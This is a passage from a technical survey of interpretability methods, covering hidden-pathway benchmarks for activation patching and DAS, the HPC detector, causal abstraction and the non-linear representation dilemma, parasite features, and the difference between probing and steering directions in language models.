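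The pathways differed in where these units sent their output. "Silent" pathways were new units that wrote directly to the model's output, "hijack" pathways drove one existing neuron, and "distributed" pathways drove 64. "In-range" pathways drove 128 neurons but kept each within its natural range, so only the combination was unusual. Liu and Chen tested whether a successful intervention had relied on a planted pathway by switching that pathway off. If the answer changed back, the intervention had worked through the wrong mechanism.

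They first tested whether wrong-mechanism successes lie further from natural activations than genuine ones. Each score in the table is the probability that a detector ranks a random wrong-mechanism success above a random genuine one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Distance is measured from the edited activation to the nearest natural activation.

| Model and task | Distance, distributed | Clamping, distributed | Distance, in-range | Clamping, in-range | Projection and clamping, in-range |
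|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, pronoun | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2, verb | 0.39 | 0.96 | 0.37 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, pronoun | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, verb | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, pronoun | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B, verb | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pronoun | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
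| Qwen2.5-7B, verb | 0.23 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

Distance from natural activations was mostly worse than chance at detecting wrong-mechanism successes, because they tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were, as in the toy network. Liu and Chen suggest that a small edit can tip the decision when a pathway pushes towards the intended answer, while genuine successes often need a larger edit. The benchmark's design probably contributes, because the planted units turn on just outside the natural range. Naturally occurring hidden pathways might be harder to reach.

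Distance is least informative for interventions that changed the answer, which are the ones researchers mainly use to draw conclusions about mechanisms. It looks more useful when the analysis also includes interventions that failed to change the answer. It then scored between 0.53 and 0.84 at identifying interventions in which a planted pathway supplied most of the decision.

Other measures of the edited activation were inconsistent. Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much natural activations vary in each direction, scored between 0.28 and 0.82 among successes. Grant and colleagues also proposed isolating the unnatural part of an edit, adding it to natural activations and checking whether their outputs change. This test scored between 0.23 and 0.87.

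These results matter for existing tools. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying the reward models used to train language models, flags edited activations with a Mahalanobis distance above 2. It labels a flagged edit pernicious if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference in output. An intervention that reverses a decision always has an effect that large, so the label for a successful intervention depends only on distance.

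### Testing what happens downstream

Liu and Chen's own detector, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), looks at the layers after the intervention. They record the range of each MLP neuron on natural prompts that lead to the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end. They then repeat the intervention while clamping every later neuron to its range. If D is the difference between the two answers' logits and D_c is the difference after clamping, then

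HPC = max(0, sign(D)(D − D_c)) / typical size of D on natural prompts.

In the extended toy network, flipping the first coordinate gives D = −1. Both ReLU terms are zero on all natural inputs, so clamping them to zero restores the output to D_c = 1, and HPC is 2. Flipping both coordinates also gives D = −1, but the ReLU terms are already zero, so clamping changes nothing and HPC is 0. Comparing the first-coordinate flip with a replacement of the whole activation, as Makelov and colleagues did for the MLP, would not reveal the hidden pathway, because both interventions reverse the output.

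HPC scored between 0.82 and 1.00 on silent, hijack and distributed pathways. The result for silent pathways is only a sanity check, because clamping those units almost repeats the operation that Liu and Chen used to identify wrong-mechanism successes. In-range pathways are a harder test because every neuron stays within its range, so clamping has little to correct. HPC scored between 0.39 and 0.70 on these pathways in the three larger models.

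To detect unusual combinations, Liu and Chen first projected each later layer's activation onto the flat region that best fits its 30 nearest natural neighbours. This raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 in both Pythia models and on Qwen's verb task. Scores were still low on the pronoun task in GPT-2 (0.57) and Qwen (0.48). For Qwen's pronouns, no detector was reliably better than chance.

HPC also has limitations that this benchmark does not test. It clamps only MLP neurons at the last position in the text, so it could miss a pathway that runs through attention or another position. Clamping can also cause later layers to compensate, which distorts the estimate. Scores for individual configurations are not very stable. When Liu and Chen reran one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics processor, some detectors' scores among successes changed by as much as 0.21.

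### Does DAS look for hidden pathways?

The DAS training objective does not favour the model's usual mechanism. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with silent, hijack or distributed pathways, between 81% and 100% of its successes on the pronoun task came mostly from those pathways. On the verb task, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but between 46% and 76% in Pythia-6.9B and Qwen. DAS relied on in-range pathways much less often.

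They also ran a version of DAS that was kept from using the model's main signal by excluding the 32 directions with the most variance and the direction that DAS had found in the unmodified model. On GPT-2's pronoun task, this version still succeeded on 12% to 26% of examples with these three kinds of pathway, and every success depended mostly on a planted pathway. A researcher could easily have mistaken this for a second, independent representation of gender.

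Liu and Chen improved DAS in GPT-2 by adding a penalty for unnatural activity in the later layers. Grant and colleagues' penalty instead compares the edited activation itself with natural ones. On the pronoun task, Liu and Chen's penalty cut the share of successes that came mostly through planted pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty did not fix restricted DAS, where 92% to 100% of the remaining successes with these pathways were still driven by them. If the genuine signal is unavailable, a penalty can make false successes rarer without making the remaining successes trustworthy. Liu and Chen have not tested the penalty on larger models.

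### How often does this happen in unmodified models?

The planted pathways show what can go wrong but not how often it does, so Liu and Chen also applied HPC to the original models. They counted the successful interventions that scored above 1, meaning that unusual neuron activity supplied more evidence than there is in a typical natural decision. For ordinary patching, mean differences and DAS, at most 0.8% of successes scored above 1 in any model and task.

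Even restricted DAS gave no sign of hidden pathways in GPT-2 and Pythia. When the researchers excluded only the highest-variance direction and the original DAS direction in Pythia-6.9B, restricted DAS succeeded on an average of 24% to 33% of examples, depending on the task. None of those 2,232 successes had an HPC above 1. They probably occurred because the genuine signal extends beyond the excluded directions, which fits Wu and colleagues' view that networks spread information widely.

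In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, about 31% of restricted DAS's successes on verbs had an HPC above 1 when one or four high-variance directions were excluded (49 of 154 and 47 of 155, respectively). On pronouns, the figures were 10 of 71 and 8 of 69. All of these cases came from interventions at the last word, where full patches and mean differences produced none. They involved normally active neurons that the intervention had pushed outside their usual range.

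Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because an unmodified model has no planted pathway that can be switched off to confirm the diagnosis. The low rates elsewhere also need caution, because in the modified models the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes from silent, hijack and distributed pathways but at most 2.6% of those from in-range pathways. The results are good evidence that standard interventions on these tasks rarely depend on individual neurons leaving their normal range, but they provide almost no evidence about unusual combinations of neurons that each stay within their normal range.

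### Is it enough to stay near natural activations?

Keeping edits close to natural activations is sensible, but it does not guarantee that the network will process the edited activations in its usual way. In Makelov and colleagues' three-neuron example, all natural activations lie on the line (x, 0, x). The genuine intervention, which copies the third neuron, gives (1, 0, 5), at a distance of √8 from that line. The illusory intervention gives (3, 2, 1), which is closer, at √6. *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that copying only the component along a single direction never moves an activation further than replacing the whole activation with the source's, so a limit on the size of the edit cannot rule out a dormant pathway.

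Another precaution is to intervene on subspaces that carry little information about each other, so that exchanging one between inputs is less likely to create an unnatural combination. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) looks for such subspaces. This would help with illusory directions like Makelov and colleagues', where the two sides of the split are strongly related. But in the toy network with activation (3z, z), this method would keep both coordinates together in the direction (3, 1), and the researcher would again be unable to tell which coordinate the output uses.

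Even an activation copied whole from a natural run can conflict with the rest of the network, which is still processing a different input. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the measured effect of patching one component also includes its interactions with the states of others. In GPT-2's name task, these interactions can hide components whose importance depends on others or make them look more important than they are. Manifold steering, used in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), keeps the edited activation on a fitted manifold, but methods like this control only the layer where the edit takes place.

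A claim about the network's normal mechanism also needs evidence from the layers after the intervention. If the intervention's effect disappears when activations in those layers are kept within their natural ranges, the effect is not enough on its own to support the claim. If the effect survives, it does not depend on individual neurons leaving their usual ranges, but it could still come from a pathway that the network does not normally use and whose activations stay within those ranges.

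## Can causal tests do without assumptions about geometry?

A causal test that sets no limit on the shape in which a network stores a concept is far too easy to pass. Most of the interventions described so far rely on a guess about this shape, because they change a direction or subspace. The theory of causal abstraction also permits parts of any shape, requiring only that changing them has the effects a hypothesised algorithm predicts.

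### When does a network implement an algorithm?

Causal abstraction defines what it takes for a network to implement an algorithm. It treats both as causal models, which are sets of variables with rules for computing each variable from earlier ones. The network's variables are its neurons, and the algorithm's are a few quantities that people can understand. Geiger, Harding and Icard state the condition with two maps. The map τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and ω does the same for interventions. The network implements the algorithm if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

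τ(the network's state after i) = the algorithm's state after ω(i).

In the simplest case, each variable has its own group of neurons. Take the earlier circuit with four binary inputs, where B₁ records whether x₁ equals x₂, B₂ records whether x₃ equals x₄, and the answer is "yes" if B₁ equals B₂. A network adapted from one of Geiger, Harding and Icard's examples has the neurons

ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁), ReLU(x₃ − x₄) and ReLU(x₄ − x₃).

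B₁ is true when the first two neurons are both zero, and B₂ is true when the last two are both zero. For the base input (1, 1, 0, 1), the activation is (0, 0, 0, 1) and the answer is "no". If a source input starts with (1, 0), copying the values of its first two neurons into the base activation gives (1, 0, 0, 1). Both pairs now count as different, so the answer should become "yes". The network implements the algorithm if its later layers give the correct answer after every such copy.

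Trained networks rarely divide their neurons this neatly, so distributed alignment search (DAS) rotates activations before copying coordinates. The rotation is an example of an alignment map. An alignment map can be any reversible function, so it never gives two different activations the same new coordinates.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that each type of map assumes something about how networks encode information. A map that uses the neurons as they are assumes that separate neurons encode separate variables. The rotations in DAS assume the linear representation hypothesis. A reversible neural network used as a map assumes very little. The definition of causal abstraction allows all three.

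In practice, researchers usually choose linear maps. One reason is that a later layer can easily use any information that a weighted sum of the activations can extract. Geiger, Harding and Icard add that they know of no causal variable with a nonlinear form in a pretrained large language model, though the onion representations in small recurrent networks show that such forms exist.

### Matching a network to the wrong algorithm

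An example with a two-number activation shows what a flexible map can do. Suppose a network computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs x₁ and x₂ is 1. At some layer, the first coordinate of the activation already equals the XOR, and the second has a different value for each of the four input pairs. The rest of the network ignores the second coordinate and outputs 1 if the first is above 0.5.

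One researcher proposes that this layer stores x₁ and x₂ separately, and that later layers combine them. Another proposes that it stores "x₁ or x₂" and "x₁ and x₂", and that later layers output 1 if the "or" is true and the "and" is false. Both are wrong, because the layer has already finished the task, but the table still gives a perfect alignment map for each.

| Input | Activation | Output | Coordinates for x₁, x₂ | Coordinates for "or", "and" |
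|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 2) | 1 | (1, 0) | (1.1, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (0, 3) | 0 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| None | (0, 4) | 0 | – | (0, 1) |
| None | (0, 5) | 0 | – | (1.1, 1) |

To test the first proposal, we copy x₁ from the input (1, 0) into the input (0, 1). The new coordinates are (1, 1), which correspond to the activation (0, 3), and the output is 0, as the algorithm predicts. This works for every pair of inputs, because the combined coordinates always belong to some input and the network answers that input correctly. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is therefore 100%. Every edited activation also occurs naturally, so checking for unnatural activations would not reveal the problem.

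In the second proposal, the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) have the same values of "or" and "and", so the map keeps them apart by using both 1 and 1.1 for a true "or". Copying "or" from (0, 0) into (1, 1) produces a combination that no input has, in which "or" is false but "and" is true. The algorithm outputs 0 for this combination, so the map assigns it to a spare activation for which the network also outputs 0.

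No linear map can do this, even for the first proposal. Copying one linear coordinate changes the activation's first number by c₁Δ₁ + c₂Δ₂, where Δ is the source activation minus the base activation and c₁ and c₂ are fixed. Copying x₁ from (1, 1) into (0, 0) must raise the output from 0 to 1, and Δ is (0, 3), so c₂ must be positive. Copying x₁ from (1, 0) into (0, 1) must lower the output from 1 to 0, and Δ is (0, 1), so c₂ must be negative.

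### The theorem

Sutter and colleagues prove that, under five conditions, a suitable map exists for any algorithm that solves the same task as the network. Three of the conditions are fairly mild. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts and digital images are. The network must solve the task, and it must be large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with one extra neuron in each layer.

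The remaining two conditions make the construction possible. One is that different inputs have different activations in every layer. The activation then determines the input, and therefore any variable the algorithm computes from that input. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random initial weights almost surely meet this condition, if one ignores rounding. They also tested 1,280,000 inputs to a small trained network and found no two with identical activations.

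The other condition is that, for every layer and every possible output, some activation at that layer makes the rest of the network produce that output. This guarantees enough spare activations like (0, 4). Because the network is continuous, small changes to an activation that clearly favours one output don't change the output. Each output therefore has uncountably many activations, and only countably many combinations need one. Some language models may have words that they can never rank first, which would violate the condition, but this seems to be rare.

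The general proof follows the same steps as the XOR example. The map gives every natural activation a unique number in each new coordinate, so any single coordinate identifies the whole input. It then assigns each unnatural combination to a spare activation that produces the answer the algorithm requires. In effect, the map contains a lookup table of the algorithm's answers, which the later layers only turn into outputs.

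The theorem is narrower than the claim that any network implements any algorithm. It covers only algorithms that give the same answers on every input. It also does not guarantee that training would find the map, or that a learned map would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as extreme overfitting.

### What flexible maps find in practice

To see whether training can find such maps, Sutter and colleagues repeated the original DAS experiment on the four-object equality task, using reversible neural networks as alignment maps. The network they studied had three layers of 16 neurons and solved the task almost perfectly. With the reversible maps, IIA was close to perfect in all three layers. With linear maps, it fell substantially in the third layer for two of the algorithms they tested, one that stores both comparisons and one that stores only the first. A researcher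 who used only linear maps could therefore conclude that these variables are available only in the earlier layers.

The most flexible maps also reached over 80% on an untrained network with random weights. But for an algorithm that stores the first object itself, every type of map stayed near chance (50%). A reversible network could fit 1,000 training examples of this algorithm with over 99% accuracy, but reached no more than 55% on 1,280,000. The map that exists according to the theorem was probably too complicated for the reversible network.

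The second task was to complete sentences like the one about Mary, John and the drink. The hypothesised variable recorded whether the giver was the first or the second person mentioned. Sutter and colleagues tested four Pythia language models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the larger two learn the task, but with flexible maps, randomly initialised models of all four sizes reached 100% IIA. The theorem doesn't cover untrained models, because they don't solve the task, so the problem is wider in practice than the theorem describes.

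The maps needed less flexibility as training went on. The largest model began to solve the task at around step 3,000, but an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later. Linear maps came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and their score rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that the network encodes in another form, but if they allow any map, they can get a perfect score from a network that has learned nothing. There is no principled way to choose a limit between these two extremes.

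### Are linear maps safe?

Restricting maps to linear ones would exclude the XOR construction, but the causal test would then depend on a geometric hypothesis. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that some spurious matches would remain even with this restriction.

Suppose an activation is (g, n), where g is −1 for men and +1 for women, and n is −1 for singular subjects and +1 for plural ones. The rest of the network outputs "is" when n is negative and "are" when n is positive, and doesn't use g. We can re-express the activation as (g, n − g), which is a reversible linear map. A sentence about one man has the activation (−1, −1), so its new coordinates are (−1, 0). Copying g from a sentence about one woman changes these to (1, 0), which corresponds to the activation (1, 1), and the network outputs "are". The experiment seems to show that the network uses the subject's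 gender to determine the verb's number. The edited activation also occurs naturally, in sentences about several women.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a parasite feature. It links a direction that distinguishes the inputs to a causally unrelated direction that steers the output. They prove that a linear map can link any such pair if the gap between the two classes of input along the first direction is large enough relative to the spread within each class. Rotations can also link them, under stricter conditions. If g were −2 or +2 in the example, copying the component along (1, 1) would make the verb plural.

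In Pythia-1B, researchers trained maps to produce the false rule that "woman" makes a verb plural. Rotations had some effect, but a slightly more flexible map worked much better. It rotates the activation and then applies a second linear map to only two of the new coordinates.

That rule is implausible, so they also studied a plausible one. When Llama-3.1-8B adds 27 and 64, it might store a variable that records whether to carry a 1 to the tens. If so, replacing its value with the one from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to locate this variable in an earlier benchmark, but the slightly more flexible maps located it in most layers.

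Three further results suggest that the match was spurious. First, the direction that separated inputs with a carry from those without was at right angles to the direction along which the answer changed by 10. For genuine subject–verb agreement, by contrast, the inputs already lay in the regions that produced the corresponding verbs. Second, deleting the two-dimensional subspace lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, although later layers might have compensated. Third, and most persuasively, the same type of map could make the carry shift the answer by amounts other than 10, which no sensible method of addition does.

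We could also limit how much the maps can lengthen vectors, as well as limiting the maps' shape. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines representations with linear maps that cannot lengthen any vector. A similar limit on interventions would exclude the first gender example, where a difference of length 2 between source and base leads to an edit of length 2.8. It would still allow rotations, and therefore the version with larger values of g.

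### Generalisation and simplicity

Testing the alignment map on new inputs in the usual way does not solve the problem, even though a lookup table is useless for inputs that are not in it. The scores of 80% and 100% on untrained networks already came from held-out test examples.

A stricter version of the experiment better distinguished the trained model from the untrained one. In the main language-model experiment, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues used separate sets of names for training and testing, they could no longer align the untrained 410-million-parameter model, even with flexible maps. The trained model still reached 100% with a flexible map and a reasonably high score with a linear one.

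Testing on new names separated a model that had learned the task from one that had not. It is less clear whether such tests can determine which of several algorithms a trained network uses, or how different the new inputs have to be. In the equality task, the test inputs were freshly drawn lists of random numbers, yet flexible maps still scored over 80% on an untrained network, probably because the maps had themselves learned to compare the objects.

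A researcher could also prefer the simplest map that reaches a given score. Researchers had the same debate about probes and never agreed on how much added accuracy justifies a more complex probe. Sutter, Minder and colleagues are inclined to trust linear maps because the scores of these maps followed the model's progress most closely, but they admit that they cannot justify this formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may learn part of the task.

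A useful precaution is to report each map's score on both the trained network and an untrained copy. The eight-layer map scored almost the same on the trained and untrained versions of the largest Pythia model, so its score on the trained model was no evidence of what the model had learned.

### Does every implementation explain something?

Philosophers faced a version of this problem long before deep learning. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if a physical system runs a program whenever its states can be mapped onto the program's states, then almost every system runs almost every program. David Chalmers replied that the mapping must also preserve the causal relations between the program's parts. The 2025 theorem weakens that reply, because its maps preserve those relations for all the interventions it covers.

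Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the result. On their account, implementation is always relative to a class of permitted maps, and if all maps are permitted, a network implements every algorithm that the theorem covers. They don't consider this absurd, because the map gives control over the network. It specifies how to edit the activations so that the network responds as if one of the algorithm's variables had changed. But they deny that every implementation explains the network's behaviour.

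A good explanation should also predict what happens in new situations. Suppose a child can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation, meaning that both pairs match or both pairs differ. If the child has learned the general algorithm, they should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. This prediction is justified only if arrows set the same internal variable that faces do. A map built to fit a list of known inputs gives no reason to expect that. Geiger and colleagues cite a study by Huang and colleagues as evidence that better maps exist. In that study, variables located with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on altered versions of a task.

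If a state's causal role in an algorithm determines what it represents, and the network implements every algorithm, claims about what the network represents are too easy to justify. It also becomes hard to say that the network has misrepresented anything. If it wrongly treats one pair of faces as matching, some more complicated algorithm describes its behaviour perfectly, including that case. To call the case an error, one has to prefer a simpler algorithm that fits slightly less well, perhaps because the simpler algorithm predicts more.

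Geiger and colleagues therefore conclude that causal role alone is not enough for either explanation or representation. They expect the right restrictions on maps to vary between tasks and between kinds of system, such as brains and artificial networks. This gives researchers a good reason to prefer some maps to others, but they still need assumptions about geometry. They can treat those assumptions as hypotheses and test them by predicting behaviour on new inputs.

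### Which variables can be recovered?

In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) ask which variables the available evidence can determine. They begin with computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal claim, using a model that refuses harmful requests as their example.

| Level | Question | What a positive result supports |
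|---|---|---|
| Association | Do activations predict whether the model refuses? | Refusal can be read from this layer |
| Intervention | Does changing the activation change how often it refuses? | This edit affects refusal on the prompts tested |
| Counterfactual | Would a change have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it answered? | This edit would have worked in that run |

Evidence from one level doesn't support claims at a higher one. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half were worded so that readers could take them as claims at a higher level than the evidence. They inferred each claim's level largely from verbs such as "encodes", so the study measures how authors word their claims more than how often those claims are wrong.

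Counterfactual questions should be easier to answer for a neural network than for most systems, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with any edit and see its effect. But to find out what would have happened if one concept had been different, the researcher has to know which edit changes only that concept, and this again depends on the alignment map.

Even evidence from the right level may fit several answers. A variable is identifiable if the evidence determines it, apart from harmless differences such as the order or scale of the coordinates. An autoencoder, for example, turns each activation into new coordinates and then reconstructs the activation from them. Any reversible change to these coordinates allows an equally good reconstruction, because the reconstruction step can undo it, so reconstruction error cannot determine which coordinates correspond to real concepts. Sparse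 autoencoders narrow the choice by preferring coordinates that are mostly zero, but this doesn't guarantee a unique answer.

Additional data can help. Joshi and colleagues describe sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of texts that differ in an unknown set of concepts. If the differences are varied enough, the method provably recovers the concepts that change, up to their order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together, it cannot separate them. The toy activation (3z, z) has the same problem, because no natural input changes one coordinate without the other.

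Some purposes need less than full identification. Joshi and colleagues suggest that finding the right block of coordinates may be enough for steering, whereas editing a single piece of knowledge requires the individual coordinates. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) assume that each concept has its own block. They prove that blocks always keep their causal meaning if one re-expresses the coordinates within a block in any reversible way, reorders the coordinates while keeping track of which block each belongs to, or combines these changes. Any other reversible change breaks at least one possible match between blocks and concepts.

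For example, we can replace two binary variables (x₁, x₂) with (y₁, y₂), where y₁ is x₁ XOR x₂ and y₂ is x₂. No information is lost, but setting x₁ to 0 now means copying y₂ into y₁, because 0 XOR x₂ is x₂. An intervention that set one variable to a fixed value now depends on the other variable. With the right blocks, a researcher can therefore ignore how the coordinates are arranged inside each block, but has to avoid mixing coordinates from different blocks. The theorem takes the division into blocks as given, and a flexible alignment map makes that division too easy to find.

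## Is the best direction for detecting a concept also the best for changing it?

Even if a concept corresponds to a single direction, researchers can look for the direction that best separates examples with the concept from examples without it, or for the one that steers the output most effectively when added to an activation. Many researchers use one direction for both purposes. They train a probe, steer with its weights, and treat a change in the output as confirmation that the network uses the concept. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) warns of a "predict/control discrepancy", meaning that the best vector for predicting a network's behaviour may not be the right one for controlling it.

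### Why a good detector differs from the mean difference

Suppose the average activation is (0, 0) for false statements and (2, 1) for true ones, so the mean difference Δμ is (2, 1). Within each class, the two coordinates are uncorrelated and have variances of 4 and 0.25. The classes are further apart in the first coordinate, but the gap of 2 there is only one standard deviation, while the gap of 1 in the second coordinate is two standard deviations.

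The Fisher discriminant takes this spread into account. If Σ_W is the covariance within the classes, its weights are

w = Σ_W⁻¹Δμ = (2/4, 1/0.25) = (0.5, 4).

The directions (0.5, 4) and (2, 1) have a cosine of about 0.55, so they are 56 degrees apart. If the activations in each class follow a normal distribution, no score separates the classes better than the one from (0.5, 4). With that direction as the detector, a random true statement scores higher than a random false one 94% of the time, compared with 81% for the mean difference, (2, 1).

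Now suppose the researcher edits the activations of false statements along the discriminant until each score has risen by the average gap between the classes. This adds (0.15, 1.23) to each activation. The edited false statements now have the same average score as true ones, but their first coordinate has moved by only 0.15, when the natural difference is 2. The edit produces 8% of the natural change if later layers read truth from the first coordinate, and 123% if they read it from the second. The researcher can't determine from the discriminant which coordinate those layers read.

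The mean difference doesn't reveal this either. But suppose later layers read the concept as r·h for some unknown vector r, and this value is higher on average for true statements. Then r·Δμ is positive, so adding the mean difference always raises the value. No other direction guarantees this. For example, if r = (1, −0.5), the value is 1.5 higher on average for true statements, yet adding (0.5, 4) lowers it by 1.5. The research group EleutherAI argues along these lines that edits along the mean difference are optimal in the worst case.

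The guarantee covers only which way the value moves, not how far. If later layers use only the second coordinate, a push of length 1 along the discriminant changes that coordinate by 0.99, while one of the same length along the mean difference changes it by 0.45.

### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists met this problem when they used classifiers to find out where in the brain a signal comes from. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two sensors. One records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and the other records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second sensor from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). The two weights are equal in magnitude, although the second sensor records none of the brain signal. A surgeon who used the weights to decide where to cut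 could remove the wrong tissue.

Haufe and colleagues call the classifier's weights a filter, and the way the signal shows up in the measurements a pattern. A filter has to amplify the signal and also cancel everything else, so a large weight may serve either purpose. For a single filter w, the pattern is proportional to

Σ_h w,

where Σ_h is the covariance of all the data. The two sensors have the same form as the activation (z + n, n) in the earlier example of concept removal, whose covariance was [[2, 1], [1, 1]]. Multiplying this matrix by (1, −1) gives (1, 0), which correctly places the signal in the first coordinate only.

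In the true–false example with equally large classes, Σ_h is [[5, 0.5], [0.5, 0.5]]. Multiplying it by the Fisher discriminant, (0.5, 4), gives (4.5, 2.25), which is parallel to the mean difference. The same is true of every Fisher discriminant, so the discriminant is the filter for a signal and the mean difference is that signal's pattern.

*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer et al., 2022) tested the distinction in image classifiers. The study created pairs of images with and without a concept, such as a timestamp printed on a photograph of a skin lesion, and measured how adding the concept changed the activations. In every convolutional layer of one network and on all three datasets, the mean difference aligned more closely with this change than a linear classifier's weights did, although the weights separated the two kinds of image better. These measurements don't show how moving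 the activations along either direction would affect the output.

### Testing the directions in between

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared detection and steering over a whole range of directions. They scaled each of these to length 1:

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ.

When λ is very large, the identity term outweighs the covariance and w_λ points along the mean difference. As λ shrinks, the direction accounts more for the spread within classes and approaches the discriminant. Sadeghi and Becker measure λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension. In the true–false example, τ is 2.125. Setting λ = τ gives a direction that has a cosine of 0.90 with the mean difference and a detection score of 87%. Language models have thousands of dimensions and the researchers had fewer examples than that, so Σ_W had no inverse and they could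 not compute the discriminant itself.

Pushing harder in any direction usually changes the output more, so they compared all directions at strengths that caused equal side effects. They measured side effects as the change in the model's next-word probabilities on 200 unrelated Wikipedia sentences, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each model and concept, they chose a small divergence and estimated each direction's effect at the strength that would produce exactly that divergence.

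The models were LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. For truthfulness, the detector had to distinguish true from false answers to the 817 questions in the TruthfulQA test. The steering effect was the change in the log probability of the true answer relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, the detector had to distinguish positive from negative restaurant and shop reviews, and steering had to make positive words more likely after "Overall, the experience was".

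The table gives the range of λ/τ that worked best for each purpose, counting every direction within one standard error of the best result. The last two columns compare the steering effect of the direction at λ = τ, which is close to the best detector, with that of the mean difference.

| Concept and model | Best for detecting | Best for steering | Effect at λ = τ | Same, with matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
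| Truthfulness, LLaMA | 1–3 | 316 | 21% | 29% |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 1 | 100–316 | 25% | 19% |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.3–1 | 32 | 64% | 130% |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 3 | 32 | 76% | 22% |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 3 | 32 | 79% | 34% |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1 | 10–32 | 100% | 54% |

In all six cases, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for detection was. The best detectors scored between 96% and 98%, while the mean difference scored between 60% and 89%. Gemma's mean difference was barely better than chance as a detector (60% for truthfulness and 63% for sentiment), yet steering with it changed the model's behaviour.

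Sadeghi and Becker then repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, which gave 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The separation held in 59 of them, although the two best ranges overlapped in four of those 59. The exception was truthfulness in layer 4 of LLaMA, where the mean difference did not steer the model at all.

Most of the pattern follows if the output responds only to the part of a push that lies along the mean difference. The directions near λ = τ had cosines of only 0.25 to 0.46 with that difference, and the budget allowed pushes along them to be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as one along the mean difference, so they should steer less. Across the range of directions, the predicted effects had a correlation of at least 0.91 with the measured effects in every case. The predictions were too low for Gemma, where much of the mean difference seems to contribute to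 neither detection nor steering.

### Which results were unstable?

The separation held up better than the location of the best steering direction. For sentiment, a direction between the two ends initially steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the mean difference. But the detector used up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same text for both, the advantage disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and fell from 56% to 31% in Qwen.

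Matching the texts also made the directions near λ = τ much weaker for sentiment (last column of the table). The 130% for truthfulness in Gemma is less informative because the matched prompt lacked an instruction in the original, and without that instruction the mean difference lost about two thirds of its effect.

For truthfulness, no intermediate direction clearly beat the mean difference in the layers chosen in advance, but some did in other layers. Rotating activations instead of adding a vector also gave intermediate directions an advantage of 73% in LLaMA and 40% in Qwen. This comparison was biased towards them because the method rotated activations more on the test questions than on the neutral sentences used to set the budget. The best directions for detecting and changing the concept still differed in all four cases where rotation could reach the budget.

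The result was less clear for a third concept, whether the model lacks the answer to a factual question. Sadeghi and Becker steered the models towards answering "I don't know" and measured the effect on wrong answers that the models gave inconsistently. In LLaMA, steering with the mean difference turned 44% of these answers into "I don't know", and steering with the detector's direction turned 32%. The figures were 30% and 28% in Qwen, and 18% for both directions in Gemma. A detector's direction can therefore steer well, but its detection score doesn't guarantee that it will.

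Sadeghi and Becker tested only directions given by their formula, and probes trained in other ways may behave differently. A shift in an answer's probability also need not change which answer the model gives.

### Moving directions from one model to another

Changing the coordinates of the activation space also affects detectors and steering directions differently. If we double the second coordinate in the true–false example, the mean difference changes from (2, 1) to (2, 2). The discriminant changes from (0.5, 4) to (0.5, 2), because a coordinate with larger values needs a smaller weight to give the same score.

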